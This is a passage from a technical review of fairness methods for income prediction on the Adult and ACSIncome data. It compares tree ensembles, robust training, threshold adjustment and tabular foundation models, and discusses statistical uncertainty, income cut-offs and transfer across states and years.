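Results from different papers are also comparable only if they use the same formula. For the equalized odds difference on Adult, Han, Chi and colleagues report about 14 points, apparently because they add the gaps in true and false positive rates. For the logistic regression of Zhang and colleagues, the sum of the two gaps is 14.9 points and the larger gap is 8.2. *ABCFair* divides each group's rate by the overall rate and reports the largest deviation from 1. By that measure, the same model's violation of demographic parity is 0.58, because women's selection rate is 58% below the overall rate. The difference between men's and women's selection rates is 17.2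 points.

### Ordinary trees against robust training

Gardner and colleagues tuned unusually widely when they compared 17 kinds of model for worst-group accuracy. Their eight datasets included Adult and their own version of ACSIncome. Two attributes with two values each, usually race and sex, divided every dataset into four groups. The models were:

- four tree ensembles, namely random forests and three programs for boosted trees, including XGBoost and LightGBM;
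- three other standard models: logistic regression, a support vector machine and a neural network;
- three fairness methods with boosted trees as the base model: the reductions approach, threshold adjustment and a method that transforms the features to hide the group;
- seven robust methods with neural networks as the base model, including group DRO and several versions of DRO without group labels.

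They tried a large grid of settings for each model and widened the grid when one of the best models lay at its edge. If a method had a base model, they tried every combination of the method's settings and the base model's settings. In total, they tried more than 340,000 configurations.

On every dataset, tree ensembles matched or beat the robust and fairness methods in overall accuracy, worst-group accuracy and accuracy disparity, even though ordinary tree training ignores groups. On three of the four largest datasets, including ACSIncome, XGBoost had significantly better overall and worst-group accuracy than group DRO. It also beat χ² DRO, a version of DRO that limits how unequal the weights on individual examples can become.

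Another method had the highest worst-group accuracy in only two cases. A version of DRO led on Adult, and the reductions approach led on data about crime in 1,994 American communities. Neither lead was statistically significant, and both occurred at settings where the method's overall accuracy was below its best.

Gardner and colleagues judged significance by 95% Clopper–Pearson intervals, which give the range of true accuracies compatible with the number of correct predictions on the test data. A difference is unlikely to be chance if the two intervals don't overlap, but methods with overlapping intervals may still differ, especially on small datasets, where the intervals are wide. So a finding that two methods matched is weaker than a finding that one beat the other. The intervals also don't account for the luck in picking the best of thousands of models. The frontiers seem to use the best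 test results directly, which makes every method look better than it is, most of all those with the most configurations.

### When a robust loss picks the wrong model

A builder who tunes many models needs a metric to choose among them. Across datasets and algorithms, the median correlation between overall and worst-group accuracy was 0.87, so the most accurate model will usually be good for the worst-off group too. There could still be a trade-off among the best models, because a wide grid contains many configurations that are bad for everyone, and these alone can produce a high correlation. The median correlation between the demographic parity and equalized odds differences was 0.79.

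Accuracy was far less closely related to robust losses. One such loss is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over a stated share of examples with the largest losses. Some DRO methods that don't use group labels minimise it. When Gardner and colleagues chose models by CVaR instead of accuracy, worst-group accuracy fell significantly for group DRO and χ² DRO on several datasets, but hardly changed for XGBoost.

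For example, suppose a model gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 for 86 people out of 100 and 0.1 for the other 14. The log loss for each of the 14 is 2.3, so the average over the worst tenth is also 2.3. A model that gives everybody a score of 0.5 has a loss of 0.69 for each person, including the worst tenth. By CVaR, the second model is much better, although it cannot tell high earners from low earners.

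### The costs, and a confound

Trees also took much less computing time to train. About 12,000 configurations of XGBoost on the ACSIncome data took one day on a CPU, or 7 seconds each. For χ² DRO, 3,250 configurations took 58 days of GPU time, or 26 minutes each. The results for trees also depended less on the settings, so limited tuning would reduce their performance less.

Gardner and colleagues tried robust losses only on neural networks, so their comparison cannot show whether these losses are useless. Robust losses need a model that gradient descent can adjust smoothly, and the usual programs for growing trees don't work that way. Ordinary neural networks tend to do worse than boosted trees on tabular data. A robust loss could therefore raise a network's worst-group accuracy by one percentage point and still leave it behind trees that started two points ahead. Gardner and colleagues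 acknowledge this problem and do not claim to know why trees did so well.

Singh and colleagues kept the base model fixed and still found little difference between ordinary and minimax training. This suggests that the trees themselves, rather than a disadvantage in the robust methods, explain most of the result, although the experiments left out boosted trees.

Trees can in principle be trained with group-aware losses. *OT-FairBoost* (2026) trains LightGBM with a penalty on the distance between the groups' score distributions. It computes the penalty's first and second derivatives for each person, which boosting needs. The paper reports better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than the alternatives it tested. But the penalty targets demographic parity or equalized odds, so the results don't show whether a robust loss would raise the worst-group accuracy of boosted trees.

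### Unprocessing

Cruz and Hardt asked which method is most accurate at a given equalized odds difference. They trained 11,000 models on five tasks from the American Community Survey, including ACSIncome, and on a survey of medical spending. They grouped people by race and ran the five tasks both with four groups and with only the White and Black groups.

For each task they combined four base models with several fairness methods, which gave 20 combinations, and trained each with 50 random settings. A model trained under a constraint is hard to compare with an ordinary one, because it usually has less disparity and lower accuracy. Cruz and Hardt's solution, unprocessing, removes the effect of the constraint on the thresholds and then compares the scores underneath. The full procedure was:

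1. Train 1,000 models on 60% of the data.
2. Keep each model's scores but discard its thresholds. On the validation data, another 20%, find the threshold for each group that gives the highest accuracy, with no limit on disparity. This step is unprocessing.
3. Pick the model with the highest accuracy after unprocessing.
4. Go back to that model's scores and find the most accurate thresholds for each amount of slack, from zero upwards in steps of one point.
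5. Measure accuracy and disparity on the last 20% of the data, both for the 1,000 original models and for the chosen model with its various thresholds.

In the earlier worked example with 200 men and 100 women, one classifier had an accuracy of 86.7% and a 43.75-point gap in true positive rates, and another had an accuracy of 84.3% and no gap. Neither is better on both measures. Unprocessing the second classifier moves its cut-offs back and restores its accuracy to 86.7%, so the two have equally good scores. If unprocessing had restored the accuracy only to 85%, that would have meant the fairness method had damaged the scores themselves, for example by giving high and low earners the same score.

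On all five survey tasks, adjusting the thresholds of the single most accurate model matched or beat every one of the 1,000 models at every level of disparity, within 95% confidence intervals. The same was true with two groups and on the medical data. Before threshold adjustment, the most accurate model on ACSIncome had an equalized odds difference of 38 points with four groups and 16 points with two.

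Despite this result, fairness methods can still be useful, since they produced the most accurate scores on three of the five tasks. For commuting time and employment, the method was to remove the features' linear correlation with race before training boosted trees. For changes of address, it was a version of the reductions approach. Cruz and Hardt suggest that these methods may have benefited from extra computing time. The practical advice is therefore to adjust the thresholds of the best score available, whatever training produced it.

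The theory of group-specific thresholds supports this advice when scores are nearly optimal and the law allows decisions to depend on the group. Wilms and Heitz give an example in which constrained training produced such thresholds without access to the protected attribute.

### Two studies, two questions

Gardner and colleagues studied the accuracy of the worst-off group, while Cruz and Hardt measured violations of equalized odds. A builder can't use Cruz and Hardt's result to judge how a method affects the worst-off group's accuracy. In the worked example, closing the gap in true positive rates lowered accuracy for men, the worst-off group.

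Unprocessing is useful for worst-group accuracy, though. If each group has its own threshold, changing one threshold affects only that group's error, so the thresholds that minimize overall error also minimize the error in each group. For a fixed score, there is therefore no tradeoff between overall and worst-group accuracy in choosing thresholds, as long as the groups are not defined using the label.

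A builder who cares about worst-group accuracy would thus stop after step 2 and compare the models on that measure. One who has to limit a gap in error rates would go on to step 4. Both would start with a strong base model and thorough tuning.

### Benchmarks of fairness methods

Later benchmarks cover more methods, but their rankings are hard to combine. Han, Chi and colleagues ran 45,079 experiments with neural networks on 14 datasets, testing only methods that act during training. HSIC, which penalizes statistical dependence between the predictions and the group, gave the best trade-off on tabular data. Adversarial training, in which a second model tries to guess the group from the predictions, was erratic, and a stronger fairness setting did not reliably reduce the gap. They also advise against several popular datasets because ordinary training produces little disparity on them, or a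 disparity that varies too much between runs. Adult and ACSIncome both passed this check.

*ABCFair* compares ten methods, including threshold adjustment run with Cruz and Hardt's own program. The table gives its results for ACSPublicCoverage, which is about public health insurance. The groups come from several attributes, such as sex and race, taken one at a time. A violation of 0.30 means some group's selection rate is 30% above or below the overall rate. The ordinary network had an accuracy of 78.8% and a violation of 0.50.

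| Largest violation allowed | Threshold adjustment | Reductions approach | Other eight methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 78.9% | 72.3% | 78.6% to 78.9% for seven, no result for one |
| 0.30 | 78.3% | 72.3% | none met the limit |
| 0.10 | 77.5% | 49.6% | none met the limit |

This agrees with Cruz and Hardt, since only threshold adjustment met the tighter limits while staying close to the original accuracy. But the ranking reverses when *ABCFair* evaluates scores instead of yes-or-no predictions. Threshold adjustment then has an AUC of 68% to 70%, compared with 81.2% for both the ordinary network and a penalty method designed for scores. A method that outputs only "yes" or "no" cannot rank people who get the same answer, so its low AUC is a poor measure of the quality of its decisions.

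A method's ranking can depend heavily on the set-up. Cruz and Hardt found the reductions approach to be one of the best fairness methods when they combined it with boosted trees. In *ABCFair*, on one of the same tasks, its accuracy was more than six points below that of ordinary training. The two studies used different base models and implementations, so neither result describes the method in general.

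Simson and colleagues tested whether rankings of methods carry over from one dataset to another. Their FairGround corpus contains 44 datasets, which they combined with different sensitive attributes into 136 scenarios. They ran seven fairness methods and plain logistic regression on five splits of each scenario, producing 5,440 models. No method was consistently best, and many changed the metrics by no more than 0.01. The best predictor of how much a method would change the equalized odds difference was how easily the sensitive attribute could be inferred from the other features. Builders therefore have a reason to test methods on their own data instead of relying on a published average.

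FairGround is weaker evidence about which method is best. It has only one model per method, scenario and split, so it compares single points at different levels of disparity. The base models are also not all the same. Simson and colleagues call the results illustrative.

*Software Fairness Dilemma* (2025) examines how eight methods for tabular data affect each group. Gains for one group came with losses for another, unlike in earlier studies of images and text. Moving thresholds on a fixed score would produce the same pattern, because it only trades one kind of mistake for another. A better base model can in principle help every group, so the pattern holds for the methods tested but not necessarily for all methods on tabular data.

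### Tabular foundation models

The strongest challenge to boosted trees now comes from tabular foundation models, such as the well-known TabPFN family. A developer trains such a model once, on a huge number of datasets that are often synthetic. For a new task, the model takes the labelled rows together with the rows to classify and predicts the missing labels without further training.

Some fairness methods don't fit this design. Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025), in *Towards Fair In-Context Learning with Tabular Foundation Models*, point out that the models then available did not accept weights on individual rows, which rules out reweighting. Kenfack and colleagues instead varied which labelled rows the model received, supplying either equal numbers from each group or only people whose group was hard to predict from their other features. The second approach reduced disparities more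 consistently, with little loss of accuracy.

A much larger study followed in August 2026. Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026), in *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, combined five prediction tasks from the American Community Survey with three sensitive attributes (sex, age and race) and eight states, which gives 120 tasks of roughly 3,500 to 12,000 people each. They also trained their own model, FairTFM. While it learns to predict labels, a second part of the network tries to predict the sensitive attribute, and training changes the shared layers to make that harder. These are the averages over all 120 tasks:

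| Model | Accuracy | Demographic parity difference | Equalized odds difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabICLv2 (foundation model) | 77.1% | 12.0 points | 14.0 points |
| TabPFNv2.5 (foundation model) | 77.0% | 12.1 | 14.5 |
| Random forest | 74.5% | 11.3 | 14.7 |
| XGBoost | 74.4% | 11.6 | 14.4 |
| Logistic regression | 72.8% | 10.7 | 13.4 |
| FairTFM, weak fairness setting | 72.9% | 7.7 | 9.8 |
| FairTFM, strong fairness setting | 68.8% | 5.9 | 7.2 |

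In the table, TabICLv2 is 2.7 points more accurate than XGBoost, and its disparities are about the same. Its demographic parity difference is 0.4 points larger and its equalized odds difference is 0.4 points smaller. This comparison hardly supports Kenfack and colleagues' conclusion that the two leading models' accuracy comes with a substantial loss of fairness.

The foundation models' lead over XGBoost may also be overstated, because the trees and the logistic regression ran at their default settings. Kenfack and colleagues cite wider benchmarks in which foundation models match or beat heavily tuned trees, so tuning probably wouldn't eliminate the lead, but its size on these tasks is uncertain.

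How much accuracy FairTFM loses depends on the base model used for comparison. With the weak fairness setting, it is 4.1 points less accurate than TabPFNv2.5. But FairTFM builds on a much smaller network, and when Kenfack and colleagues trained that network without the fairness components, it reached a similar accuracy with larger gaps between groups. Most of the 4.1-point difference therefore seems to come from the smaller network. Kenfack and colleagues also acknowledge that the best trade-offs in their graphs come from intermediate stages of training, which a user could find only with a validation set.

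In a comparison on ACSIncome for Alabama over a range of slacks, FairTFM was competitive with the reductions approach when the sensitive attribute was sex. For age, the reductions approach had the better trade-off on equal opportunity and equalized odds. The 120-task table has no row for threshold adjustment, a comparison that is needed given Cruz and Hardt's results. A builder could apply a separate threshold for each group to TabICLv2's scores, and if those scores are close to correct probabilities, the theory predicts a strong result.

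A smaller study, *Causal Pre-training Under the Fairness Lens* (Liu, Khalil and Goel, 2026), illustrates the problem of fixed baselines. It found TabPFN more accurate overall than three standard models, with moderate and inconsistent gains in fairness, but its random forest had only 50 trees of limited depth, and it did not include boosted trees. Even against these baselines, TabPFN had no advantage in one test on Adult. The study trained the models on 500 people after removing 70% of the women with long working hours. TabPFN, the forest and logistic regression all reached 81% accuracy, and a small neural network reached 82%. The demographic parity difference, averaged over race and sex, was 23 points for TabPFN and 16 for the forest.

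### Whether the older rankings still hold

Boosted trees are no longer the clear best default on datasets of a few thousand people, where a builder should now also try a foundation model. The case for foundation models is less clear on the full ACSIncome data, which covers more than 1.6 million people. Boosted trees can use every row, but Kenfack, Ebrahimi Kahou and Aïvodji (2025) report limits of 10,000 rows for one version of TabPFN and 500,000 for the first TabICL.

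These benchmarks do not directly update the finding about worst-group accuracy, because their main results are about gaps between groups. A more accurate base model would probably improve accuracy for the worst-off group too, but an average accuracy over 120 tasks cannot confirm this.

Tests have continued to support threshold adjustment for yes-or-no decisions when the allowed departure from the fairness criterion is adjustable. Rankings of the other fairness methods change with the dataset, the base model, the metric and the kind of output, so builders have little reason to trust a ranking from a single benchmark.

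### A checklist for reading a results table

- Is there a row for a well-tuned ordinary model, such as boosted trees, and one for always predicting the more common class?
- Do all rows use the same people, features, split and base model?
- May every method use the person's group when it makes a prediction?
- How many configurations did each method get, and how much computing time?
- Do the rows have the same disparity? If not, is there a frontier, or at least a version of threshold adjustment with the same slack?
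- Which data and which metric did the researchers use to choose the models?
- What is the formula for the disparity, and does it apply to scores or to decisions?
- Are the changes in percentage points or in per cent? A fall from 12 to 8 points is also a "33% improvement".
- Does the table give each group's accuracy, or only the gap?
- Are the differences larger than the variation between splits?

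## Judging what a result on income data establishes

A result on Adult or ACSIncome comes from particular people, one income cut-off and a few states or years. Before relying on it, a builder should check whether it could be due to chance, depends on how the researchers set up the task, holds in other places and years, and bears on what happens to people.

A recent claim to test comes from Kim, Jo and Chae (2026), in *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*. They start from TabPFN-3, a tabular foundation model, and retrain 8,320 of its parameters, or 0.016%. These parameters control how much weight the model gives each labelled example when it predicts for a new person. Nobody has to supply sex or race for the training. One version of the method, GR, guesses the groups by clustering similar people within each income class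 and then applies group DRO. The other, MS, makes predictions from several subsets of the training data and trains against the worst mixture of them. These are the worst-group accuracies on ACSIncome, averaged over three training runs:

| Trained on | Tested on | TabPFN | GR version | MS version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arizona | Arizona | 59.9% | 70.4% | 69.3% |
| Massachusetts | Massachusetts | 77.0% | 70.9% | 72.8% |
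| Michigan | Michigan | 63.5% | 71.9% | 71.4% |
| Arizona | Massachusetts | 61.6% | 69.7% | 73.8% |
| Massachusetts | Michigan | 71.9% | 66.4% | 70.5% |
| Michigan | Arizona | 59.1% | 68.8% | 71.4% |

Within states, the average gain is a little over four points for both versions. Across states it is about four points for GR and eight for MS.

### Sampling error

A group's accuracy on test data is only an estimate of its accuracy in the wider population. If a model is right about a share *a* of *n* test cases, the 95% margin of error is about

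1.96 × √[*a*(1 − *a*)/*n*].

At 80% accuracy, this gives 7.8 points for 100 people, 2.5 for 1,000 and 0.8 for 10,000.

The Adult test set has enough men and women to estimate accuracy precisely for each sex. For the logistic regression whose confusion matrices Zhang and colleagues published, the margin of error is 0.7 points for each sex, so chance cannot explain the ten-point accuracy gap. The true positive rates are less certain because only 590 of the women are high earners. The gap in those rates is 8.2 points, with a margin of error of 4.3 points, so the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 4 to 13 points.

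The lowest of several observed accuracies is also biased downward. If a model's true accuracy is 80% for each of five groups of 100 people, the observed accuracies will scatter around 80% with a standard deviation of 4 points. The lowest of the five will be on average 1.16 standard deviations below 80%, and the highest will be equally far above it. The expected worst-group accuracy is therefore about 75%, and the expected gap between the highest and lowest accuracies is about 9 points, even though the model is equally accurate for every group. With 20 such groups, the expected figures are about 72.5% and 15 points.

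Lum, Zhang and Bower (2022), in *De-biasing "bias" measurement*, found the same problem in six common summaries of group differences, including the gap between the highest and lowest group. They simulated 5,000 people in 5 to 150 equal groups, and every summary came out too high on average. For the variance between groups, the excess has an exact formula:

expected observed variance = true variance + average squared standard error.

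In the example with five groups, the true variance is zero and the second term is 0.04² = 0.0016, so the groups appear to differ with a standard deviation of 4 points. A researcher can estimate the second term from the data and subtract it, but the minimum has no equally simple correction.

The bootstrap is a common way to compute a confidence interval for a complicated statistic such as worst-group accuracy. The researcher resamples the test set with replacement, computes every group's accuracy, records the lowest, and repeats this a thousand times or more. Finding the minimum again in each repetition matters because a different group may come last each time. An interval for only the group that came last in the original data doesn't account for the researcher having picked that group for its low score.

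But resampling adds more noise to already noisy data. In the example, the resampled accuracies have a standard deviation of about 5.7 points around the true value, and the lowest of them averages about 73.4%, which is further from 80% than the original estimate of 75.3%. This drop gives some indication of the size of the bias, but adding it back would correct less than half of the error. If one group is clearly the worst, as men are on Adult, the bias almost disappears because the same group has the lowest accuracy nearly every time.

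Lum and colleagues tested the bootstrap on the variance, using 100 groups of 50 people. The table shows how often a nominal 95% interval contained the true value in 1,000 simulations:

| Method | All groups equally accurate | Groups unequally accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Plain bootstrap | 0% | 15.4% |
| Corrected for one round of noise | 0% | 67.6% |
| Corrected for both rounds | 99.7% | 94.9% |

Formal guarantees that hold for any population are even wider. Bastian, Leblanc and colleagues (2026), in *PAC-Bayesian Generalization Guarantees for Fairness on Stochastic and Deterministic Classifiers*, generalise an earlier bound on the gap between two groups. For each group, this bound adds at least √[ln(4√*m*/δ)/(2*m*)] to the observed gap, where *m* is the group's size and δ is the accepted risk that the bound is wrong. With δ at 5%, this term is 18 percentage points for a group of 100 and 2.1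 for a group of 10,000. Bastian and colleagues also derive tighter bounds, but their width still depends on each group's size.

### Paired tests and pooled groups

A comparison of two models is more precise if both are tested on the same people. Suppose that, in a group of 1,000, a new model corrects 50 of the old model's mistakes and makes 30 new ones, so it is two percentage points more accurate. If each model had its own test group of 1,000, the margin of error on that difference would be about 3.4 points. When both are tested on the same people, only the 80 cases where the models disagree affect the difference, and the margin falls to 1.7 points. For worst-group accuracy, the researcher can apply both models to each bootstrap sample and record the difference between their worst-group accuracies.

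Many researchers merge small groups to get narrower margins of error, for instance by comparing White people with everyone else. If a model is 85% accurate for 900 people in one group and 60% accurate for 100 in another, the merged group has an accuracy of 82.5% with a margin of only 2.4 points, and the 25-point difference is no longer visible. It is safer to publish each small group's accuracy and margin alongside the merged figures.

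A single overall test can also miss a difference when every group is kept separate. Lum and colleagues trained boosted trees on Adult and compared true positive rates across five races and across eight age bands, the smallest of which had about 15 people in the test set. The uncorrected intervals indicated clear differences by race and by age, but the intervals included zero after correction for both rounds of noise.

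This does not show that the rates are equal. The variance gives a race with only a handful of high earners as much weight as White people, so noise from the smallest groups can hide a difference between larger ones. Ding and colleagues found a gap of 11.5 points between White and Black high earners on their reconstruction of Adult. If they used the same test set as in their cut-off experiments, it contained about 160 Black high earners, and the estimated gap is imprecise, with a margin of error of roughly 8 points, but the interval excludes zero.

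### Variation between training runs

All these margins apply to a single trained model, but training again may produce a different model. Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, trained a small neural network on ACSIncome 50 times with the same split of the data. The F1 score, a measure of how well the model finds high earners, hardly changed between runs, but the average of the gaps between women and men in true and false positive rates varied much more.

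To find the cause, they varied one source of randomness at a time and tracked the gap through training. The gap rose and fell together across runs that differed only in their starting values, with an average correlation of 0.94, but the correlation was only 0.04 when just the order of the training examples differed. The examples the network had seen most recently largely determined the gap. High-earning women, the smallest group by sex and income, were almost twice as likely as any other group to have their predictions change during training.

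Ganesh and colleagues could also change the gap on purpose. They trained already trained networks for one more pass through the same data, ordered so that the last batches contained equal numbers of high-earning and low-earning women. This reduced the gap about as much as some established fairness methods. A researcher who reports one run could therefore mistake the effect of data order for the effect of a method. The problem is smaller for logistic regression, because full training leads to nearly the same coefficients whatever the order.

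Repeating the runs takes a lot of compute for large networks. The gaps at different points late in a single run had almost the same distribution as the gaps at the end of many runs, so Ganesh and colleagues suggest using the gaps from the single run instead. Neither approach covers the variation that comes from choosing different people for the training or test set.

Repeating a comparison on random splits shows how much the result varies with the split. In Han, Chi and colleagues' ten splits of Adult, the gap in true positive rates had a standard deviation of 2.9 points. With that much variation, comparing two methods on ten separate splits each leaves a margin of error of about 2.7 points on the difference in their average gaps. With three splits each, the margin is about 6.6 points. Using the same splits for both methods should narrow the margin. However, splits of one dataset share many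 people, so the real uncertainty is larger than calculated.

Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023) draw a stronger conclusion in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*. They trained 101 models on resampled training data for each of ten splits, and did this for many datasets and types of model. They report that after averaging over models, most benchmarks come close to equal error rates across groups, even without a fairness method. Adult, with groups defined by sex, was one of two exceptions.

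Cooper and colleagues may have understated the gaps, however, because they seem to have divided false negatives by everyone in the group instead of by the high earners. For random forests on Adult, they report false negative rates of 5.3% for women and 11.6% for men. Zhang and colleagues' logistic regression missed 45% of high-earning women and 37% of high-earning men, which amounts to 4.9% of all women and 11.0% of all men, close to the figures for the forests. Dividing by the whole group makes the logistic regression appear to miss men more often, although it misses a larger share of high-earning women.

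Their averaged models also make no prediction for people on whom the 101 models disagree too much. On Adult, the error rate was close to 40% among the people left out and 8% among the rest, and the procedure left out men more often than women. Part of the improvement in fairness therefore comes from leaving out people who are hard to classify. Neither problem affects their evidence that single models are unreliable. On COMPAS, for nearly a quarter of the test cases, two random forests trained on different resamples agreed only about half the time, as often as they would by chance.

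Three training runs are few to support Kim, Jo and Chae's claim, but the differences between states are a bigger source of uncertainty. The GR version gained 10.5 points in Arizona and 8.4 in Michigan but lost 6.1 in Massachusetts. If these three states were a random sample of all states, the average gain of 4.3 points would have a margin of error of more than 20 points.

### The income cut-off

Ding and colleagues used the exact incomes in their reconstruction of Adult to vary the income cut-off from $6,000 to $70,000. At each cut-off, they trained boosted trees without a fairness method and with each of three such methods: the reductions approach, threshold adjustment, and learned fair representations (LFR), which re-encodes people's features to hide their group. Both accuracy and the size of the disparities changed substantially with the cut-off.

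The usual $50,000 cut-off was a high income in 1994, especially among women and Black people. Achieving demographic parity or equal opportunity lowered accuracy significantly more near $25,000, close to the median, than near $50,000. A paper that tests only the standard task can therefore understate the accuracy lost by meeting either criterion at a more central cut-off.

Demographic parity should reduce accuracy most at middling income cut-offs, where the gap in base rates between men and women is widest. Suppose the logarithms of men's and women's incomes are normally distributed with the same spread, and that 30% of men and 11% of women earn above $50,000. If the cut-off falls until 64% of men and 36% of women are above it, the gap grows from 19 to 28 percentage points. With women as a third of the population, the accuracy that even a perfect classifier loses by equalising selection rates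 then rises from 6.4 to 9.2 points. At very low or very high cut-offs, the gap shrinks because nearly everyone is on the same side.

The income cut-off can also change which sex has the lower accuracy. Always guessing the more common class for each sex is right for 89% of women and 70% of men at $50,000, but for 64% of each at the lower cut-off in the model. Below that cut-off, women would be closer than men to an even split between the classes, so they would probably be harder to predict.

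The cut-off also affects how metrics relate to each other. When Ding and colleagues enforced demographic parity with the reductions approach, the remaining gap in true positive rates grew steadily as the cut-off rose. At high cut-offs, there were so few high earners that the intervals around this gap became too wide to compare methods meaningfully.

Using the $50,000 threshold on newer data also changes the task. The threshold is at the 63rd percentile in ACSIncome, and $50,000 in 1994 had the buying power of about $85,000 in 2018. The share of people above the threshold also varies by state. According to counts in *Context matters for fairness* (2022), 49.5% of the people in Connecticut's data earn more than $50,000, compared with 36% in Arizona and 28% in Arkansas.

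This may explain much of the pattern in Kim and colleagues' results. Their groups combine one attribute with the label, so worst-group accuracy is the lowest true positive or true negative rate. In a state like Arizona, where fewer than half of people are high earners, a threshold of 0.5 tends to miss many of them. Any change that makes the model predict "high" more readily will raise the lowest rate. Massachusetts is richer and probably closer to an even split. TabPFN already reached 77% for the worst group there, so there was less to correct.

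The paper's other benchmarks fit this explanation. On online shopping data, where only about 15% of sessions end in a purchase, the GR version raised worst-group accuracy from 58.3% to 81.7%. The average gain over five benchmarks, including Adult, was 24.6 points, far more than on ACSIncome. Lowering the threshold on TabPFN's original scores might achieve much of this gain without retraining, but the main tables do not include that comparison. They also average the four groups' accuracies with equal weight, so they do not show how overall accuracy changed.

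### Other states

Ding and colleagues also repeated their comparison separately in each state. LFR cut the gap in selection rates between racial groups by 10% in some states and hardly at all in others. Threshold adjustment for demographic parity lowered accuracy by less than 1% in some states and by nearly 5% in others. A national average would not show this variation.

When boosted trees trained on data from one state were tested on data from the 49 others, accuracy and the gap in selection rates between groups could each go up or down. A model whose thresholds were adjusted to meet demographic parity in the training state often failed to meet it in other states.

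A builder must therefore decide where to enforce a constraint. Ding and colleagues compared one national model with separate models for each state, measuring the gap as White people's selection rate minus Black people's:

| Training | National model: accuracy | National model: gap | State models: accuracy | State models: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 81.7% | 17.7 points | 82.8% | 16.9 points |
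| With LFR | 78.7% | 16.6 | 79.4% | 14.0 |
| With adjusted thresholds | 79.2% | 0.3 | 80.2% | −0.6 |

The state models were about a point more accurate than the national model with and without adjusted thresholds, so adjusting thresholds lowered accuracy by roughly 2.5 points for either kind of model. But national parity and parity within each state are different goals, because a national model can have equal selection rates overall while selecting White people at a higher rate in one state and Black people at a higher rate in another.

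A model fitted in one state may perform worse in another for two reasons. The mix of people may differ, for instance because more of them work in farming. The same features may also go with a different income, as when a nurse with the same education and hours earns more in one state than in the other. Reweighting the data can correct for a different mix of people fairly easily, but the second change makes the model's scores wrong.

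Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, tested 86,000 model configurations on natural shifts in five tabular datasets and found that changes in how features relate to the outcome were the most common. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (2022) found strong evidence of changes in the mix of people between states, which seems to conflict with that result. But it compared two simplified descriptions, a change only in the features and a change only in the share of high earners, and neither allows the change that Liu and colleagues found most often.

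Estimating the share of high earners in a new state is difficult, even though it requires no individual predictions. *Augmented Inverse Hybrid Weighting* (2026) tested new methods for this task that clearly improved on simple weighting, but their confidence intervals still missed the true share too often for several states, including California, New York and Tennessee.

Some methods are designed to behave stably across places. *A Comprehensive View of Fairness through Distributional Stability* (2026) trained models on data from 80,000 people in California, chose settings on three other states and tested on 11 more, where between 68% and 95% of residents were White. Its method, STABLE, kept the disparity closest to its target in the new states, with accuracy similar to or higher than that of the alternatives. Shifty, another method designed for such shifts, lost much of its accuracy and ended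 up furthest from the target. Testing on new states is a stronger design than randomly splitting one state's data. But because the settings were chosen on three other states, a builder with data from only one place could not copy the procedure.

In Kim and colleagues' transfers, the new method did better when the training data came from Arizona or Michigan and worse when they came from Massachusetts. The gain therefore seems to depend on the training state at least as much as on the transfer itself.

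Small samples limit how precisely any of these tests can measure accuracy for minorities. The files in *Context matters for fairness* include about 83 Black people in Alaska and 142 in Hawaii, so an accuracy of 80% for Black Alaskans has a margin of error of nearly 9 percentage points even if all of them are used for testing. The survey reaches only about 1% of the population each year. In a simulation for Nebraska, *Fairness Issues and Mitigations in (Differentially Private) Socio-Demographic Data Processes* (2024) found larger errors in the survey's estimates for Native American, Black and Asian residents than for White residents, while the error for the whole population stayed within the intended limits.

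### Other years

Models transferred better to later years than to other places. Ding and colleagues trained boosted trees on national data from 2014 and tested them on each year up to 2018. Accuracy fell slightly, but the gap in selection rates stayed almost constant with or without a fairness method, so a model that met demographic parity in 2014 still met it in 2018.

Rising pay probably explains part of the lost accuracy, because it puts more people above the fixed $50,000 threshold. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* likewise found that, within a state, the share of high earners was more likely to have changed between 2014 and 2018 than any of the features. The economy grew steadily in those four years, so stability over them is weak evidence about a recession, when some groups may lose work sooner than others. It is also weak evidence about a gap as long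 as the 24 years between Adult and ACSIncome.

### From a wrong prediction to a harm

The label in both datasets records whether a person's income was above a threshold. Nobody used the predictions to decide an application from anyone in the data. The "false negatives" were high earners whom a program misclassified years later, with no effect on their lives.

To say that a method would make lending fairer, a researcher would need several facts that these data lack:

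- who would apply, since applicants may differ from workers in general;
- what the lender would do with a score, including the size and price of the loan;
- whether each person would repay, and whether the loan would leave them better off;
- how applicants and lenders would change their behaviour once the system was in use.

Accuracy cannot replace these facts, because it counts all mistakes equally. Suppose a new model removes 200 of the 697 false positives among men in Zhang and colleagues' test data and adds 150 false negatives. Men's accuracy rises by half a percentage point. If a "high" prediction led to a loan, 200 fewer low earners would receive one and 150 more high earners would be turned away. The change would reduce harm only if lending to a low earner did more than three-quarters as much damage as refusing a high earner, and neither Adult nor ACSIncome records how those harms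 compare.

Ding and colleagues make a similar distinction. They offer their datasets for studying algorithms and leave the study of inequality in work, housing or education to researchers who know those fields. They relate this distinction to criticism of criminal-justice benchmarks, in which researchers used risk-assessment records without enough attention to how courts work.

Data about real decisions fill some of these gaps but have others of their own. Under the US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, lenders report applications and what they did with them. Cooper and colleagues prepared these records for research and trained random forests on 244,107 cases from New York in 2017. The average difference in false negatives was 0.7 points between Hispanic and other applicants, compared with 6.3 points between the sexes on Adult. Both figures seem to be calculated with the same unusual formula.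 Combining the models increased the mortgage difference to 1.1 or 2.2 points, depending on the procedure, but reduced the difference on Adult.

So a pattern found on income data may not reappear in lending, even with the same learning method. The two comparisons also involve different groups, so the setting may not be the only cause of the difference. Mortgage records are also incomplete, because they show which applicants lenders refused but not whether those applicants would have repaid. A model that predicts lenders' decisions perfectly therefore reproduces their mistakes.

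The same problem occurs in criminal justice and medicine. The COMPAS data record new arrests, which depend on policing as well as behaviour. Hospital records typically confirm a disease only in patients a doctor decided to test, so a model may look accurate for a group whose cases doctors often overlook. In such settings, showing that a better prediction helped anyone usually requires a trial, or at least a follow-up of people on both sides of the threshold.

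### What the datasets are good for

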